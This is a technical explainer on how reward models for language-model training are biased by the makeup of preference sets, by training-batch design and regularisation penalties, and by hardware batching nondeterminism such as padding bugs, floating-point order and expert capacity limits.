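The reward model was built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model and trained for 150 steps, and the results were averaged over three runs. The test used 1,000 pairs, each with one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the annotator's choice about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible when annotators choose GPT-4 only 70% of the time. After training on sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher than GPT-4's.

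The design made this result likely. With three GPT-4 responses in every set, GPT-4 needed more than 75% of the choices to get the higher score, and it got about 70%. With two responses from each model, the threshold would have been 50%, and the same annotators should have produced no reversal. Xu and colleagues also report only one prompt, though they say that others gave similar results. Their annotators switched between two fixed tastes and were indifferent among GPT-4's answers, which would not be true of people who cared even slightly about the differences. The experiment confirms that a neural reward model trained on text can make the predicted error, but not how often real preference data are unbalanced enough to cause it.

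### Pairs, first choices and rankings

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is "not pronounced" in ordinary training on pairs. They suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings this way.

Whether conversion helps depends on what the annotators recorded. If they recorded only their first choice, the obvious conversion counts the chosen response as beating each of the others. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, a type-1 person who chooses y₂ then contributes no comparison between y₁ and y₃, although that person prefers y₁ to y₃. The recorded comparisons between y₁ and y₃ therefore split 30 to 40, the same misleading ratio as before. If annotators rank all the responses, the data include the missing comparison.

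| Data from the same population | Type 1's score minus type 2's |
|---|---|
| Direct pairwise comparisons | +0.41 |
| First choice from three, softmax model | −0.29 |
| First choice from three, converted to pairs | −0.29 |
| Full ranking of three, Plackett-Luce model | +0.69 |
| Full ranking of three, converted to pairs | +0.41 |

The Plackett-Luce model ranks the popular type first but overestimates its lead, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) at each step of the ranking. Converting the full rankings to pairs gives the correct lead.

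Some training methods can still go wrong with pairwise data, however. Inclusive learning, for example, aims for a policy whose outputs reflect the spread of people's preferences, and it scores each response by its log-probability. If 60% of people prefer type 1 responses to type 2, the policy should produce type 1 60% of the time, and it does when there are ten possible responses of each type. But with ten responses of type 1 and 100 of type 2, Xu and colleagues calculate that type 1's share falls to 15/115, or 13%, even though every annotator compared only two responses. To match the pairwise choices, each type 2 response needs two thirds the probability of each type 1 response, and there are ten times as many type 2 responses. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more equivalent wordings than one that takes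 ten.

Developers can also reduce repetition within the sets of responses. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled independently from one model included a response reflecting traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They wanted to learn preferences that ordinary sampling misses, but such sets should also contain fewer near-copies that divide annotators' choices between them. The softmax model's bias remains wherever one kind of answer still appears more often in a set than another.

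### How a third option changes human choices

Research on human choice has found three main ways people violate IIA. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) traces them to papers from 1972, 1982 and 1989. Suppose annotators are choosing between a short answer and a detailed one, and a third answer appears.

- In the similarity effect, the new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles. A paraphrase of the detailed answer would take most of its choices from the detailed answer.
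- In the attraction effect, the new option is clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other, and it makes the better one more popular. A version of the detailed answer with a factual error could lead more people to choose the correct version.
- In the compromise effect, an option gains because the new one puts it in the middle. An answer three times as long could make the detailed answer seem like a reasonable length.

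The softmax model can't produce any of these three effects, because adding a response always lowers the probabilities of the others in the same proportion. The failure that Xu and colleagues found requires only the similarity effect. The other two effects would also make an annotator's choice between two responses depend on which third response the developers included. All three findings predate chatbots, so they don't show how large the effects are when people choose among written answers.

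### Tests on votes and language models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for effects of similarity in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They reasoned that when two answers are alike, a voter's personal tastes affect both equally, so a small difference in quality should decide more of the votes. The results supported this prediction. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Across pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts from the scores. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.

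These votes cover only pairs, so Bakshi and colleagues also gave LLM judges sets of three answers. When they pooled choices across prompts, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from that answer. The odds between the original two answers shifted by about 10%, whereas IIA predicts no shift. Within a single prompt, the shift was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges. The within-prompt result is more relevant here because a reward model scores responses to a given prompt. The pooled shift may arise partly because sibling models do well on the same prompts.

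Rajput and colleagues found larger effects in Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. Their preregistered study used almost 300,000 calls, mainly to classify customer requests by intent. They started with the correct label and the strongest wrong label, then added a third label.

Adding a label similar to the wrong answer raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have lowered them, and the data ruled that out. When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while the softmax model predicts a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, and a perfect substitute would have received half.

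A second model, Kev-4B, scores each label separately before converting the scores to probabilities, as a pointwise reward model would. Adding the paraphrase hardly changed its odds between the original two labels, close to what IIA predicts, so the correct label lost probability too. Fixed scores therefore don't prevent near-copies from distorting a choice. Both models were doing classification tasks with correct answers, not judging the quality of responses.

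*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a weaker assumption using only pairs. If every choice comes from one underlying ranking plus independent random noise, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The three-response population in the previous section violates this rule because A beats C less often than B does. The preferences of the language models in the study also violated it on every dataset, by more than sampling error could explain. Changing the noise distribution in the softmax formula would not fix this, but allowing several underlying rankings improved predictions.

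### Choice models that drop IIA

One way to drop IIA is to model different types of annotator, as Xu and colleagues do with dog lovers and cat lovers. Another is the nested logit model, which puts similar options into groups. A person in effect chooses between "dog" and the cat group, then between the words in that group, so adding "feline" need not reduce how often people choose "dog". The developer has to specify the groups in advance.

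The correlated probit model learns the similarities from data. It gives each response an average utility and assumes that people's deviations from these averages follow a joint normal distribution. Responses that appeal to the same people have positively correlated deviations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can determine these correlations, but that choices of the best of three responses can. For example, if all the averages are equal, every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations are.

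Sets of three responses therefore cause the error in Xu and colleagues' example, but they also contain the information needed to correct it. A softmax model can't use that information because it has no parameter for similarity between responses.

The practical gains so far are modest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their model on data about sushi, jokes and films, not on responses from language models. They predicted which of two items a person would prefer from that person's ranking of four others. On the sushi dataset in which every person ranked every item, median accuracy was 68% with best-of-three training and 66% with the ordinary softmax model. On the other datasets, the two were within about a percentage point of each other.

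The correlated probit still can't produce the attraction effect. It assumes that each person has a fixed utility for every option and picks the highest, so adding an option can reduce the number of people who choose an existing one but never increase it. A model can explain attraction only if an option's value depends on the other options in the set. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proposes such a model, which ranks the options on each attribute and adds up the results. A decoy that is worse than one option raises that option's rank, and so its score. But the model can't reproduce the compromise effect, because a middle option ranks second on both attributes and the sum never puts it first.

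Some models replace r(x, y) with a score r(x, y, S) that also depends on S, the set of responses being compared. They can describe human choices more accurately, but they no longer assign one number to each response. A developer who wants to use such a score as a reward has to decide which other responses belong in S.

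## How training batches and data rounds affect the scores

When developers train a reward model, they divide the comparisons into batches and update the weights once per batch. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary Bradley-Terry training would reach the same score differences however the comparisons were grouped, because the best fit depends only on the full pool of comparisons. Real training runs use each comparison only once or twice, so the grouping can affect the result. Some methods also take rejected responses from the batch or use the batch as a reference point for the scores.

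### Keeping one prompt's comparisons together

OpenAI's researchers found that the grouping of comparisons mattered when they trained the reward model for InstructGPT (2022), a predecessor of ChatGPT. Their annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons too closely and did worse on new ones. When they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, it no longer overfitted.

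Thirty-six pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons, because they involve only nine texts and one annotator's opinion. Each response appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, a single pass through the data updates the weights on the same text at eight different points. The top response is preferred every time, and the model can lower its loss by memorising that text instead of learning what makes it good. If the annotator mistakenly ranks the worst response first, the data contain eight wrong labels that all favour it.

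With all 36 pairs in one batch, the model makes a single update that reflects the whole ranking. If all nine scores start out equal, the response ranked fifth wins four pairs and loses four, so the upward and downward changes to its score cancel. If the same pairs arrive separately, the model raises that score at some steps and lowers it at others, and each time it may learn to rely on an accidental feature of the text.

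Grouping also saves computation, since the model scores each of the nine responses once instead of scoring two responses for each of 36 pairs. If developers average the loss over each prompt's pairs, a prompt with nine responses counts as much as a prompt with four, instead of six times as much.

Repeating the training data sometimes helps, though. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that for eight of 18 combinations of starting model and dataset, the best reward model had trained for two passes through the data instead of the usual one.

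### Using the rest of the batch as rejected responses

A batch can also supply the comparisons themselves. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on mathematical web pages with no annotators at all. They cut the text into chunks of 1,536 tokens (word fragments) and split each chunk into a prefix of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. The prefix plays the part of the prompt, its true continuation is the preferred response, and every other continuation in the batch is a rejected response, known as an in-batch negative. For prefix pᵢ with continuation rᵢ, the loss is

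loss for prefix i = average over all j ≠ i of −log σ(s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ))

where s is the score. A batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

Nobody has judged the quality of any of this text. The true continuation of a muddled explanation beats a brilliant passage from another page. The result that Pukdee and colleagues derived for winners and losers from two separate generators indicates what the model learns instead. If the negatives are independent draws, the best-fitting score, apart from a constant for each prefix, is

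s(p, r) = log P(r | p) − log Q(r)

where P(r | p) is the probability that text r follows prefix p, and Q(r) is the probability of drawing r as a negative.

Q depends on the other passages in the batch. Suppose the prefix introduces a problem about the diagonal of a room. If the negatives come from unrelated pages, almost any passage about room diagonals is much more probable under P than under Q, so it scores well even if its algebra is wrong. If the negatives come from the same page, they are also about room diagonals, so being on topic raises the score only a little. The score then depends more on whether the passage follows from this particular prefix.

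Easy negatives also come to contribute little to training. Once the true continuation leads a negative by 5 points, the gradient from that comparison is σ(−5), or 0.7% of the maximum. In a batch with 30 such negatives and one hard negative that trails by half a point, the hard one supplies about two thirds of the gradient. This matters because a competent policy rarely strays off topic, and a reward model that has learned only to recognise relevance can't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one when both address the question.

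Fan and colleagues compared two ways of cutting the text, using Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most questions require picking the one correct response out of four. Cuts that could fall in the middle of a sentence improved the overall score by 7.7 percentage points, while cuts only at sentence boundaries improved it by 0.8. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of the negatives. The sentence-preserving method discards many stretches of text, so its batches contain more unrelated passages, while the other method often puts neighbouring chunks of one page in the same batch. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the difficulty of the negatives separately. The two methods also pack the text differently, and a broken sentence gives the model a grammatical clue to the right continuation.

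Larger batches also helped. The table shows the highest gain reached during training, in percentage points, for a reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

| Negatives per prefix | Maths | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| 15 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| 31 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.7 |

All three runs used the same 11 million tokens, so the larger batches produced more comparisons from the same text and were more likely to include a hard negative.

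These gains started from about 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the trained model reached 36.2%. A Skywork model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%. Fan and colleagues' best reward model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, and scored 57.0%.

They then used that 7B reward model for GRPO training. A 3B Llama policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But the policy also reached 39.9% when the reward came from the same Qwen model with a random scoring layer and no reward training, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the web text. The trained reward model beat this control for both policies on both maths benchmarks, but only by 0.7 to 2.1 points. Each figure is the best test result from five epochs, which inflates the results for every run, including the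 control.

The method may be more useful as a step before training on ordinary preference data. Training on a mixture of four curated preference datasets raised the RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points when it started from the base Llama model, 10.4 points from the web-trained reward model, and 13.1 points from Llama's instruction-tuned version.

### Keeping the batch average near zero

Fan and colleagues added a penalty on the square of every score, which pulls all scores towards zero. This made the reward model more reliable for best-of-n selection. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the penalty roughly doubled the best improvement over the untrained reward model, from 2.8 points to more than 5. Without the penalty, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, eventually below that of random selection. They suspect that the unpenalised model gave very high scores to a few bad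 responses, which a larger set of candidates is more likely to include.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use a different penalty, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (mean of all scores in the batch)²

The mean covers both the preferred and the rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, usually 0.001.

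Hong and colleagues introduced the penalty to control the size of the model's internal representations. A reward model's score is the length of its final layer's weight vector, times the length of the response's representation, times the cosine of the angle between the two. In their runs, the weight vector's length stayed close to 1 throughout training. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the score gap between a correctly ordered pair widens, so training widened the gaps partly by making the representations longer. Hong and colleagues argue that the resulting spread in representation lengths is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar text. With the penalty, the lengths varied less and stayed in a similar range on new prompts and responses.

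Differentiating the penalty shows that it pulls every score in a batch equally, in proportion to the batch mean. Their explanation of the penalty's effect has a gap because they state that it pulls each response back in proportion to that response's own score, which would restrain extreme scores directly. Scores of +10, −10, +10 and −10 have a mean of zero and incur no penalty. Scores of 6, 5, 5 and 4 incur a penalty of 25 (before multiplying by λ), and training pushes all four down equally. The penalty restrains an extreme score only if nothing else in the batch offsets it, and then it shifts the rest of the batch by the same amount.

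The formula is closely related to the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to give their reward models a shared zero point. With one pair per batch, the two are the same apart from a constant factor. With many randomly chosen pairs, the expected penalty is

(overall average score)² + (variance of the pairs' average scores) / (number of pairs in the batch)

The second term discourages prompts from having different zero levels, but it is very weak with the 128 pairs per batch that Hong and colleagues used. Neither term directly limits the gap within a pair. Fan and colleagues' penalty does, because the average of the squared scores includes their full variance. The model uses the same weights for every response, so an equal push on every score can still change the gaps between them, but it is unclear why this should improve the gaps.

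The measured gains are small but consistent. Hong and colleagues took responses by 17 language models from the UltraFeedback dataset and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. They trained on one pair of responses for each of 51,200 prompts and then tested for overoptimisation, their term for when a reward model keeps improving on familiar data but not on new data. Their four test sets combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. The table shows the results for a reward model built on the 3B version of Qwen2.5.

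| Prompts | Source of responses | Measure | Bradley-Terry alone | With batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar models | Accuracy | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New | Familiar models | Kendall's τ | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| Familiar | New models | Kendall's τ | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| New | New models | Kendall's τ | 0.587 | 0.611 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across four reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the penalty improved all 12 values of τ, by 0.001 to 0.024.

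Two alternative losses give mixed support to the theory about size. The first, which pushes preferred and rejected scores further apart, did worse than plain Bradley-Terry in every test, as the theory predicts. But the second, which removes the effect of size by dividing by the scores' magnitude, did worst of all, so the size of the scores must carry some useful information.

Hong and colleagues tested the penalty on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, by comparing a published 8B Skywork reward model with versions they trained on the same data. At λ = 0.01, accuracy on pairs with subtle differences rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score stayed at about 70%. They cite earlier evidence that accuracy on subtle pairs predicts how well a policy will turn out, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

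They also trained policies with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. They sampled two rollouts per prompt, so the training signal depended only on the difference between the two scores, and any effect of the penalty must have come from changing that difference. ArmoRM's scores for the policy stopped improving about halfway through training with plain Bradley-Terry rewards but kept rising with the penalty.

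In a second experiment with the 8B reward models, the policy's length-corrected win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 9.02% with the penalty and 8.41% without it. Hong and colleagues describe this difference of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% gain. Responses averaged 1,337 in length with the penalty and 2,180 without it, so the policy did at least as well with much shorter responses.

### When the policy moves away from the data

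The source of the responses affected accuracy far more than the choice of loss did. With plain Bradley-Terry training, the Qwen reward model agreed with ArmoRM on about 85% of pairs when the prompts were new but the language models that wrote the responses were familiar, and on about 79% when both were new. Agreement was almost as low for new models on familiar prompts, so nearly all of the drop came from the change of models.

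Part of that drop may occur because the new models' answers are harder to rank, not because they are unfamiliar. The 17 original models range from GPT-4 to much weaker systems such as Alpaca-7B, while the four new ones are all small open models, so their answers are probably closer in quality. Even so, a policy in training also gives its reward model unfamiliar responses, because each update changes the kind of response the policy writes.

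Suppose the first policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and annotators usually prefer the longer ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn that longer answers are better. Training then pushes the policy towards 800-word answers, which annotators would find tedious. The reward model can only extrapolate to score them, because its data contains no answers that long. If annotators now compare 800-word answers with 600-word ones, the new data can correct the scores for long answers.

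Meta's developers followed this approach for Llama 2 (2023), repeatedly collecting comparisons between responses from their latest chat models, updating the reward model and retraining the policy. Each new round changes the pool and can also change each prompt's arbitrary zero. If the policy's average score is 2.0 under the first reward model and 3.0 under the second, the policy hasn't necessarily improved. To measure progress between rounds, developers need to score the old and new policies with the same reward model or compare their responses directly.

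Hong and colleagues suggest including responses from many different language models from the beginning. This gives the reward model wider coverage, but the data can't include responses from a policy that doesn't exist yet. Hong and colleagues used responses from finished models in their tests and did no retraining on new comparisons, so their results are only indirect evidence for collecting comparisons repeatedly.

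A reward model can also be mismatched with the policy before policy training begins. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT (an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before PPO. Reward models that matched the policy raised this average to around 60, whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2 or somewhere in between. But some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy.

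Those reward models came from a different lineage. Some, for example, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. They share the policy's model family and tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, but their instruction tuning was different. Performance was also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO, though lineage had the stronger effect.

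The same benchmark predicted best-of-n results much better. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from the Tulu policy, and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on the chosen responses. A high-scoring reward model could be good at selecting among the policy's responses and still work poorly for training it.

One possible explanation is distribution shift. Best-of-n uses only responses from the original policy, while PPO changes the policy at every step and may lead it to produce responses that a mismatched reward model scores inaccurately. Another is the scale of the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, but PPO weighs their size against a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the same penalty can be too strong for one reward model and too weak for another. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with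 a weaker penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05) and still found the gap, but two settings cover a narrow range. Measuring the reward models' accuracy on responses from successive stages of training would help separate the two explanations, but they compared only the finished policies. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and adapting it to one's own setup, instead of using the published model.

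## Why the same response can score differently in a different hardware batch

Chips run language models fastest when they process many texts at once, so developers usually pass responses to a reward model in batches. The other texts in a batch can change a pointwise reward model's score for a response, although they would make no difference in exact arithmetic. The cause may be a software error or rounding, and in some models the texts compete for parts of the network.

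### Padding, truncation and where the score is read

A batch is a table of tokens with one row per text, and every row must be the same length. The software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens and adds a mask that makes the model ignore them. The longest text in the batch determines how much padding a response gets. If the mask fails, the model treats the padding as part of the response.

Padding also makes the score harder to locate. A reward model outputs its score at the end of the response, and the software often finds that position by searching for an end-of-text token. Some models use the same token for padding. If truncating the text to a maximum length removes the real end-of-text token, the software reads the score from the wrong position. That position can depend on the padding, and therefore on the other responses in the batch.

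The Interconnects newsletter post *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a truncation error of this kind in a reward model built on Mistral 7B. The tokenizer cut off the last tokens and didn't add an end-of-text token, even though the setting for adding one was on. Padding on the left avoids some of these problems because every response then ends at the last position in its row.

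### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 10, 0.04 and 0.04:

(10 + 0.04) + 0.04 = 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.0

10 + (0.04 + 0.04) = 10 + 0.08 = 10.1

In the first line, each small number is lost when the computer rounds 10.04 to 10.0. In the second, the computer adds the small numbers together first, and their total is large enough to affect the rounded result. A reward model adds thousands of products at every layer, often storing the results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits.

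Batch size affects the order of addition through kernels, the programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains that a kernel can give each of the chip's cores whole sums to calculate when the batch is large. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results.

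Changing the batch size changes the result of a matrix multiplication. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, at 12 batch sizes from 1 to 64. On every GPU and matrix shape, the first row's result at 11 of the 12 sizes differed from its result at batch size 1. The twelfth was presumably batch size 1 itself. A common explanation had been that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is rarely why results differ. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

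This effect does not reflect the quality of the other responses. If a developer replaces them with different texts of the same length, the hardware still adds the numbers in the same order, unless the model has experts of the kind described below.

The shift is also repeatable. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored the answer options for 225 multiple-choice questions. Changing the batch size from 1 to 8 moved their scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, which changed five or six answers, depending on the method. Repeating the batches of eight for 11 of the questions gave identical scores. Averaging repeated scores from the same batch therefore doesn't remove the error.

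A single test can easily miss the problem because the effect varies with batch size and input length. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that with 384-token inputs, batches of 8 and 16 changed the numbers behind more than half of a small Qwen model's decisions, but batches of 32 changed none. At 512 tokens, no batch size made a difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that when a model read a whole text in one pass, as a pointwise reward model does, batch-size differences disappeared above 4,000 tokens. Each token adds a row to the matrices, so a long response can keep the chip busy without other responses in the batch.

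### Experts with limited capacity

Some large models are mixtures of experts. Certain layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some implementations also limit how many tokens each expert can process per batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula:

capacity of each expert = k × C × B × T / n, rounded to a whole number

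Here B is the number of texts in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each text, n is the number of experts, k is the number of experts per token, and C sets how much spare capacity the experts have.

Suppose texts A and B, each two tokens long, share a layer with two experts, and k and C are both 1. Each expert can then process two tokens. If the same expert ranks first for all four tokens and A comes first in the batch, A's tokens fill that expert, and B's tokens either skip it or go to the other one. If B comes first, B's tokens fill it instead.

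In this case, the content of the other texts matters as well as their number. If developers score a group of rollouts for one prompt in a single batch, the rollouts are probably similar enough to be routed to many of the same experts, which would make crowding more likely.

*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reported that image models with 16 to 32 experts commonly dropped about 15% of tokens. But the limit is a design choice. Hayes and colleagues note that the default version of Mixtral-8×7B, a popular open model, has no limit and so doesn't have this problem. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that routing without dropped tokens performed about as well as the study's default. Even without a limit, rounding can send a token to a different expert when the router's scores for two experts are almost equal.

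### The RewardBench case

RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, comes with a tool that measures how often a reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. A user found that the result depended on the batch size. On the same UltraFeedback comparisons, the model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost scored the preferred response higher 42.9% of the time at batch size 1, 47.6% at batch size 2 and 48.0% at batch size 3. The investigation dates from around the middle of 2024, since Interconnects' *rlhf roundup 2024* mentions both it and a competition due to run through July.

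The clearest bug was in a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. When the investigators put five copies of the same text in one batch, the scores were −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the largest gap would mean people prefer one copy to an identical one 68% of the time. The copies were the same length, so padding wasn't the cause, and a different type of model gave all five the same score. Interconnects attributes the bug to Hugging Face's widely used software library, which hadn't implemented batching for DeBERTa but gave no warning.

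For the other models, the researchers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left. The table shows agreement on 985 pairs, along with the mean margin (the average preferred score minus the average rejected score).

| Reward model | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 | Mean margin at batch size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, before the changes | 43.1% | 47.7% | not reported | −0.09 |
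| Beaver, after the changes | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% | −0.09 |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0.82 |
| A stronger, correctly implemented model | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 2.64 |

Before the changes, Beaver's agreement rose by 45 pairs between batch sizes 1 and 5, but its average preferred score went from 2.6370 to 2.6371 and its average rejected score from 2.7235 to 2.7238. Agreement depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. If a preferred response scores 2.71 and the rejected response 2.70, lowering the first score by 0.02 turns an agreement into a disagreement but lowers the average preferred score over 985 pairs by only 0.00002.

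*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows mathematically why small shifts can flip many decisions. If the scores follow a bell curve and the decision threshold is at the median, a disturbance that accounts for 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and a 10% disturbance flips 14.4%. The number of flips grows with the square root of the disturbance's share of the variance. Overall accuracy usually changes less, because flips that correct errors offset some of those that create them.

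That cancellation makes rounding an unlikely explanation for Beaver's 45 pairs. If flips in either direction were equally likely, about 500 of the 985 pairs would have to flip for a net change of 45 to fall within two standard deviations of zero. The changes to truncation and padding cut the difference between batch sizes 1 and 5 from 4.6 percentage points to 0.1, which suggests a bug. Some variation remained, since agreement still reached 47.9% at batch size 3.

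The results don't clearly support the suggestion in Interconnects that models with wider margins should be less sensitive to this noise. Between batch sizes 1 and 20, the stronger model gained 11 pairs and the OpenAssistant model gained 10, although the stronger model's mean margin was three times as large. Sensitivity depends on how many pairs have margins near zero, which can't be determined from the mean.

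### Batch-invariant inference

Interconnects concluded in 2024 that an error of 1–3% was unavoidable in most results of this kind. Developers can now remove the part of that error that comes from batch size by using batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each text in the same order regardless of how many other texts are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did this by using one fixed configuration for matrix multiplication and splitting the long sums in attention into pieces of a fixed size.

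They tested the method by asking a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next token. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

The method makes inference slower. In a test with 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the vLLM inference engine took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed.

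Developers soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another inference engine, and vLLM now has one too. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that the slowdown is still substantial for real servers, and proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it and redoing any part that fails. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed, which made generated sequences agree 100% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary padded batches.

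Recent estimates of the slowdown are lower. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses batch-invariant kernels in both training and inference and claims "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (2026) claims near-normal speed by preventing the current batch from influencing which kernel the engine selects. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, retuning matrix multiplication for each batch size on two types of GPU was 5–25% faster than the batch-invariant method for batches of up to 16, and 2–9% faster at batch size 32.

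Using these kernels in reward models would slow scoring but should add little to total RLHF training time, because scoring takes far less time than generating responses. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that generation takes more than 85% of the time in a training step.

However, *DiFR* (2025) points out that the results are only guaranteed to match if the model, software and type of chip also stay the same. *BlockLock* found that even at batch size 1, the default attention software on one NVIDIA GPU could produce two different outputs from the same prompt. Batch-invariant kernels also can't fix a faulty mask or remove an expert's capacity limit.

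### Measurements on reward models and judges in 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues converted OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model to run in different software and compared its scores at batch sizes 1 and 8. The scores were identical on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU. The largest gap between identical copies in the RewardBench investigation was almost 500 times as large, so the DeBERTa architecture probably did not cause that gap.

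A score difference of 0.0016 can reorder only responses that are almost tied, although normalising a group of nearly equal scores can enlarge the difference. But Pulipaka and colleagues used one laptop GPU and 32-bit numbers, which reduce rounding error. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs diverged much less with 32-bit numbers than with bfloat16.

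A change of hardware batch is more likely to affect LLM judges that write out their reasoning, because one different token can change everything that follows. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that results differed between runs on at most 1.5% of items in short classification tasks, but on more than 9% of maths problems with long solutions. Xie and Alanwar tested judges that wrote only short verdicts and found that running the same prompts one at a time instead of in a hardware batch changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions.

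Commercial judges can vary more, but the cause is less certain. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini had one of 7.9% with random sampling turned off. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each and found flip rates from 0.13% to nearly 10%. Ayyagari suggests batching, expert routing and differences between chips as possible causes but doesn't separate their effects.

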